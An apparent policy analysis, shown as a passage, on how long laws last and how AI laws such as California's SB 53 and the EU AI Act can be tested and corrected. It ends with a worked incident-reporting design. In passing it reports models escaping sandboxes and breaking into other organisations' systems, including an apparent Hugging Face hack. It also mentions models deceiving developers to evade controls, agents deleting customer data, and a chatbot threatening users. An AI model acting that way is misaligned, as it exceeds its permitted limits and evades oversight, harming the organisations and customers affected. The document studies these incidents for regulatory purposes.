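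Freitas-Groff found no sign that passing a policy increased support for it. The best explanation was that people stopped thinking about the policies, so nobody repealed the ones that had passed or revived the ones that had failed. This persistence was weaker for policies that attracted more attention later, as AI laws probably will. It also seemed weaker in Congress, where a failed proposal often passed later in a milder form.

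Federal programmes are less stable, especially when they are new. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 programmes the US government created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, including about a 1% chance of ending. At those rates, between a third and two fifths of programmes would end or change substantially within a decade, and about a tenth would end. About 15% ended within 20 years.

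The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that cuts and eliminations were more common when control of Congress changed parties. Control changed again when Democrats won both houses in November 2026, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. This probably threatens existing AI laws less than the pattern suggests, because Congress has passed few of them and President Trump can veto a repeal.

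These studies give different impressions partly because they count different things. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in force, while Berry and colleagues also recorded major changes. A law can last for decades without most of what its drafters wanted.

### Why some reforms stick

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows major American reforms after they passed, including airline deregulation, emissions trading and changes to taxes and farm subsidies. Congress reversed or eroded many of them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for instance, removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but later Congresses added new breaks.

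*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a book review, explains why airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had defended the old rules, some of the airlines that had benefited from those rules went bankrupt, and new airlines invested in routes that made sense only under deregulation. Few organisations were then left to ask for a reversal, and many would have lost money from one.

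Four features seem to help a law last:

- Organised groups gain from it and will defend it.
- Companies or governments have made investments that would lose value if it ended.
- An agency with its own budget and staff has reason to protect it.
- More than one party voted for it.

Patashnik's case studies provide most of the evidence for the first two features. They can't show how much each feature matters, because successful reforms often had several at once. The evidence that support across parties helps laws last is more systematic. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that Congress was more likely to repeal laws that one party had passed alone, even when the total number of votes was the same. Patashnik gives less weight to opinion polls at the time of passage, because voters haven't yet seen what the law does. Public worry about AI today therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI law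 will last.

### Which AI laws have these features?

| Law | Organised defenders | Investment at stake | Agency | Support across parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Few; the benefits are spread across the public | Small; large developers already had frameworks | Attorney general, with many other duties | Limited, but Democrats control the state |
| EU AI Act | Firms that test and certify products | Larger, as companies prepare | AI Office and national authorities | Broad; the Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 |
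| New York's hiring law | Firms that sell bias audits | Small; few employers publish audits | City consumer department | Limited, but Democrats control the city council |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Victims of intimate images and their supporters | Platforms' removal systems | Federal Trade Commission | Nearly unanimous |
| US chip export controls | National security groups | Mostly in China's own chip industry | Commerce Department | Some in both parties |

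The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, looks the most durable. Voters can picture the people it protects, and hardly anyone in politics wants to defend the images. Laws against catastrophic risk have no such group, because nobody knows who the victims would be.

Patashnik warns that a law is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are widely spread and its costs fall heavily on a few organised groups. SB 53 mostly avoids this by requiring little of developers that they weren't already doing, which makes the law easier to keep in force but limits how much good it can do. Colorado's replacement act had a similar advantage, passing almost unanimously after legislators removed the most expensive duties. But popularity within California would not protect SB 53 if Congress passed a law overriding it.

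Most of the investment at stake in the export controls works against the policy's aims. Chinese companies have spent heavily on replacing American chips, and lifting the controls wouldn't undo that. The controls also rest on executive decisions, so a president can change them without Congress. They have been in place since 2022, but their main content has changed repeatedly.

An agency can outlive the policy that created it or gave it work. The US AI Safety Institute outlasted Executive Order 14110, probably because the new administration could use the institute's technical staff and testing agreements for its own purposes. The EU's AI Office may be more likely to last because the AI Act gives it legal duties, but it is part of the European Commission, which has proposed to weaken or delay parts of the Act.

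Legislators could also deliberately create defenders for a law. If it required frontier developers to hire independent auditors, the audit firms would have a financial reason to oppose its repeal, even if the audits achieved nothing. New York's hiring law already has this problem on a small scale, since firms that sell bias audits profit from stricter enforcement whether or not the audits reduce discrimination.

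### When a durable law becomes a bad one

A law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. Suppose an AI rule does $10 million of good a year for five years. Then the technology changes, and the rule does $4 million of harm a year because it burdens safe products and misses dangerous ones.

| When the rule ends | Total effect |
|---|---|
| After 2 years | +$20 million |
| After 5 years | +$50 million |
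| After 20 years | −$10 million |

Repealing the rule after two years loses most of the benefit, but keeping it for 20 years is worse than never having passed it. The best time to end it depends on when the technology changes, which legislators can't know in advance.

Compute thresholds could become outdated especially fast. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year for five years, developers would need about 7,800 times less compute (6^5) for the same result. Yet about 85% of the federal programmes that Berry and colleagues studied lasted 20 years. If Freitas-Groff is right that laws persist because people stop thinking about them, those people won't notice when a threshold no longer makes sense.

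Other parts of an AI law should age more slowly. Protections for employees who report dangers and a duty to report serious incidents are useful however companies train their models. Legislators have good reason to make these parts hard to repeal and the numerical thresholds easier to change. But an official who can tighten a threshold quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly, and the companies it covers will keep asking for a looser one long after most voters have stopped paying attention.

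## How can a law be written so that it can be tested and corrected?

Legislators who regulate AI early may entrench a bad rule, but if they wait for good evidence, they may act too late. Singer and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Legislators can ease it by writing early laws that produce evidence, and by deciding in advance how they will test those laws and what results would make them change course.

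### Demands for proof

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that California's approach to AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands like this have a bad history. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for many years by promoting research that cast doubt on the dangers of their products, then telling governments that the science was too uncertain to act on. The paper prints unlabelled quotations about smoking from 1965, climate change from 1990 and AI from 2024 that are hard to tell apart.

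An industry can misuse a demand for proof, but people also make such demands sincerely, and sometimes they are right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban to allow more research and required a warning label in the meantime. Scientists later found that the cancer came from a process in rats that doesn't occur in humans.

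Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that waiting may not produce the missing evidence. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a risk could later help somebody sue.

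The paper therefore separates substantive rules, which restrict what companies may make or sell, from process rules, which require them to document and report what they do. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require documentation sooner. The paper sets out 15 goals for process rules, including these:

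- Developers register their most advanced models with the government, even models they don't plan to release.
- Independent experts assess the risks and report what access they had.
- Developers report serious incidents promptly.
- They document whether and how they could shut a model down.
- Courts may compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

Critics of early regulation can answer that process rules also entrench mistakes. Congress required the saccharin label in 1977 and didn't repeal it until 2000. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, warns that early choices can shape policy for a long time. If officials build a reporting system around the wrong incidents, they may spend years collecting data that nobody can use.

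Paperwork also costs small companies proportionally more. If a set of reports costs $500,000 a year to prepare, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $5 million. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list, but that doesn't help start-ups that have made no such promises. SB 53's thresholds spare most small companies this expense, but as a result the state learns little about them.

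The two sides agree more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article, with Rishi Bommasani as first author, for asking for strong evidence before governments commit to a policy. A year later, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommended "evidence-generating policy". Even the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment.

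### How SB 53 produces evidence

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), creates several streams of information:

| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers' safety frameworks | The public | At least one review a year; any material change within 30 days |
| Report on each new frontier model | The public | By the time of release |
| Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
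| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from models that large developers use internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Anonymised summaries of incidents and of employees' warnings | The legislature and governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
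| Advice on updating three definitions | The legislature | By 1 January 2027, then yearly |

The incident reports are the weakest part. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

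State officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not qualify. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped at companies that didn't disclose it. So although several companies disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026, the first yearly summary could contain no incidents, and legislators could easily mistake that for good news.

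The yearly advice on definitions won't necessarily fix this. California's Department of Technology must advise on the definitions of "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", but it doesn't have to review the definition of an incident or estimate whether the law has reduced harm. Legislators also have to pass any change. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would have been quicker, but a future attorney general could also have used the power to loosen the law.

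Californian politicians have been quick to propose corrections to SB 53, though mostly in response to evidence that did not come from the law. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that the company, which had once opposed the law, wanted it to cover models still in training or testing. In November, the Governor of California announced proposals for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A December bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

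The experts behind California's approach did not expect the law to work perfectly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluating AI is immature and that thresholds are often imperfect. They want legislators to be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. Singer and colleagues write that the state still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

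Outside researchers will have trouble filling these gaps, because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A company that removes sensitive material from a published document must keep the full version for five years, which may help investigators later.

### The EU AI Act's review clause

The EU put a timetable for evaluation into the AI Act itself, in Article 112. These are its main deadlines:

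| Deadline | What the European Commission must do |
|---|---|
| Once a year after the Act's entry into force in August 2024 | Assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Assess whether the Act should cover new areas of high-risk use, require more transparency or improve supervision |
| 2 August 2028 | Evaluate how well the AI Office works |
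| 2 August 2029, then every four years | Report on the Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | Assess enforcement |

The first yearly report, the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l’article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026), reached the Council of the EU on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Article 112 gives no calendar date for the yearly assessment, and naming one would have made clear whether the report was on time. If it was due within a year of the Act's entry into force, it was more than nine months late. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112*, an unofficial guide, lists the article as applying only from August 2026, which would make the report early.

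The later deadlines are a more serious problem because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. When the evaluation is due in August 2028, the rules on hiring software will have applied for only eight months, and the rules on AI in products such as lifts will begin that day. If the review dates don't move, the Commission will have little to evaluate. Article 112 is also mostly about the Act's coverage and institutions. The Commission must consider effects on health, safety and rights when it proposes amendments, but the article doesn't require it to collect baseline data or estimate how much harm the Act has prevented.

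### Do review and sunset clauses work?

Review clauses have a mixed record in other fields. In 1996 the EU gave database makers a new property right, to encourage them to produce more databases, and ordered a review every three years. The Commission's first evaluation appeared years late, in December 2005. It found that the right had no proven effect on production, and that the number of European databases had fallen back to about its level before the law. The Commission listed repeal as an option, but little followed because no legislator had to respond, and the right is still in force.

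Whoever wrote a law can also use a review to put off criticism. In its first report on the GDPR, in June 2020, the Commission said it was too early to draw definite conclusions. That was reasonable after two years, but a government could say the same at every review unless the law specifies what data the review must contain.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law ends unless they renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. By 1990 about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent.

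The 1994 American ban on assault weapons had both a sunset clause and a compulsory study. It prohibited the sale of certain new semi-automatic guns and new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could still buy and sell those made before the ban. Christopher Koper, who led the final government-funded evaluation in 2004, thought it was too early to judge the ban definitively because so many old magazines were still in circulation. He also expected any effect on gun violence to be small. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004.

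The researchers had done a real evaluation, but the deadline came before they could answer the main question. An AI law could have the same problem if it expired after three years and companies took two of those to comply. Opponents can also use a sunset clause to end a law without any evidence, since they only have to block its renewal, while supporters have to win a new majority, possibly long after voters have lost interest.

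Legislators could avoid some of these problems by making the evaluation due about a year before the sunset date, and by extending the law automatically if the evaluation is late. Without the automatic extension, a government that opposes the law could end it by delaying the evaluation.

### Phased starts and random inspections

A phased start can create a comparison group if officials choose at random who goes first. Mexico did this in 1998 with Progresa, which paid poor families to send their children to school and take them to clinics. It began in 320 randomly chosen villages and reached another 186 about a year and a half later. Researchers found that the payments raised school enrolment. After the party that had created the programme was voted out, the new government expanded it.

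AI laws usually phase in their duties by type of system. This makes it harder to compare systems the law already covers with those it doesn't cover yet, because hiring software and lifts, for example, differ in many other ways. Phasing also gives companies with later deadlines time to lobby for more delay, as happened in the EU. A legislature could make such lobbying less tempting by setting the order by lottery, so that no industry knew far in advance that it would be last.

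Some of the best evidence on regulation comes from random inspections. California's workplace safety agency, for example, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

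However, random selection can use up inspections on minor offenders. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged extra pollution inspections at randomly chosen factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly fell, because inspectors were already good at finding the worst polluters when they chose the factories themselves. An agency should therefore probably keep most inspections for its main suspects and set aside a fixed share for random ones. It also has to keep the choice secret until the inspectors arrive, or companies will clean up beforehand.

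Another of Duflo's experiments in Gujarat is relevant to AI audits. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. There are too few frontier developers to choose companies at random, but inspectors could randomly choose which of the developers' test records or model releases to check.

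### Choosing the metric before the law applies

Medicine provides evidence for fixing a metric in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by one American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the difference, but registration stopped researchers from presenting whichever outcome looked best as the aim of the trial.

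Politicians can still abandon a metric that embarrasses them. Britain's Child Poverty Act of 2010 set four legal targets for family incomes, to be met by 2020. A later government repealed the targets in 2016 and chose to report instead on children's exam results and households without work. It agreed to keep publishing the income figures, which let outsiders continue to check progress, only after pressure from the House of Lords. An AI law could allow officials to add new metrics but require them to keep publishing the original ones for a set number of years.

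### A worked example: reporting serious AI incidents

Suppose a state wants large developers to report serious incidents involving AI agents, so that it can warn other developers before their agents do the same thing. To test the law, the state could compare two kinds of incident at the same companies: break-ins, in which an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, and deletions, in which it destroys a customer's data without permission. Comparing that state with others wouldn't work well, because developers tend to use the same safeguards everywhere.

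From January 2028, developers would have to log both kinds but report neither. At the end of that year, a lottery would decide which kind they must start to report in 2029. The other would wait until 2031. Because nobody would know the order in advance, companies couldn't prepare for one kind early and spoil the baseline. If the lottery picked break-ins, the plan would be:

| Part of the plan | Choice |
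|---|---|
| Aim | Fewer break-ins by AI agents |
| Metric | Break-ins per million hours of agent use |
| Baseline | The logs for 2028 |
| Comparison group | Deletions at the same companies |
| Review date | 1 April 2030, using the logs for 2029 |
| Result that leads to a change | An estimated reduction of less than 20% |

The state would assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. It could choose them from a register of AI auditors, which California has already passed a law to create. The auditors would search the logs and plant some false incidents to see what share their search found. They would count each attack as one incident, however many agents took part. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho's report in Mission Local.

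Here are some invented results:

| | Break-ins, 2028 | Break-ins, 2029 | Deletions, 2028 | Deletions, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents the auditors found | 120 | 288 | 60 | 216 |
| Share they detect | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Estimated total | 200 | 360 | 100 | 270 |
| Hours of use (millions) | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Incidents per million hours | 20 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

The auditors found more than twice as many break-ins in 2029, but the rate fell by 40%. Deletions, which companies didn't yet have to report, fell by 10%. In a percentage version of difference-in-differences, the evaluator assumes that break-ins would also have fallen by 10% without the new duty:

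expected rate without the duty = 20 × 0.9 = 18

estimated reduction = (18 − 12) ÷ 18 ≈ 33%

This passes the 20% test, so the state would keep the duty and extend it to deletions in 2031. With this many incidents, a duty that did nothing would still pass by chance about 11% of the time, and one that cut break-ins by a third would fail about 16% of the time. Both error rates would be higher if a single software flaw caused many incidents. The evaluator would also have to check that companies hadn't moved staff from preventing deletions to preventing break-ins, which would make the duty look better than it was. The rate of deletions fell too, so there is no obvious sign that they did.

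If the estimate was below 20%, the law would require legislators to vote on an amendment before the end of 2030. To choose one, they could look at the share of logged break-ins that companies had reported and the number of days the state had taken to warn other developers. If companies had reported few of their break-ins, the state would need more inspections or larger fines. If the warnings had gone out late, the agency would need more staff or a deadline. If companies had reported break-ins and the state had warned developers promptly, but break-ins continued, reporting would be the wrong approach, and legislators could require developers to pass a containment test before running their agents.

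The experiment might harm some customers, who could lose data that earlier reporting of deletions would have saved. The state could limit the harm by requiring immediate reports of any life-threatening incident, whichever kind the lottery had picked.
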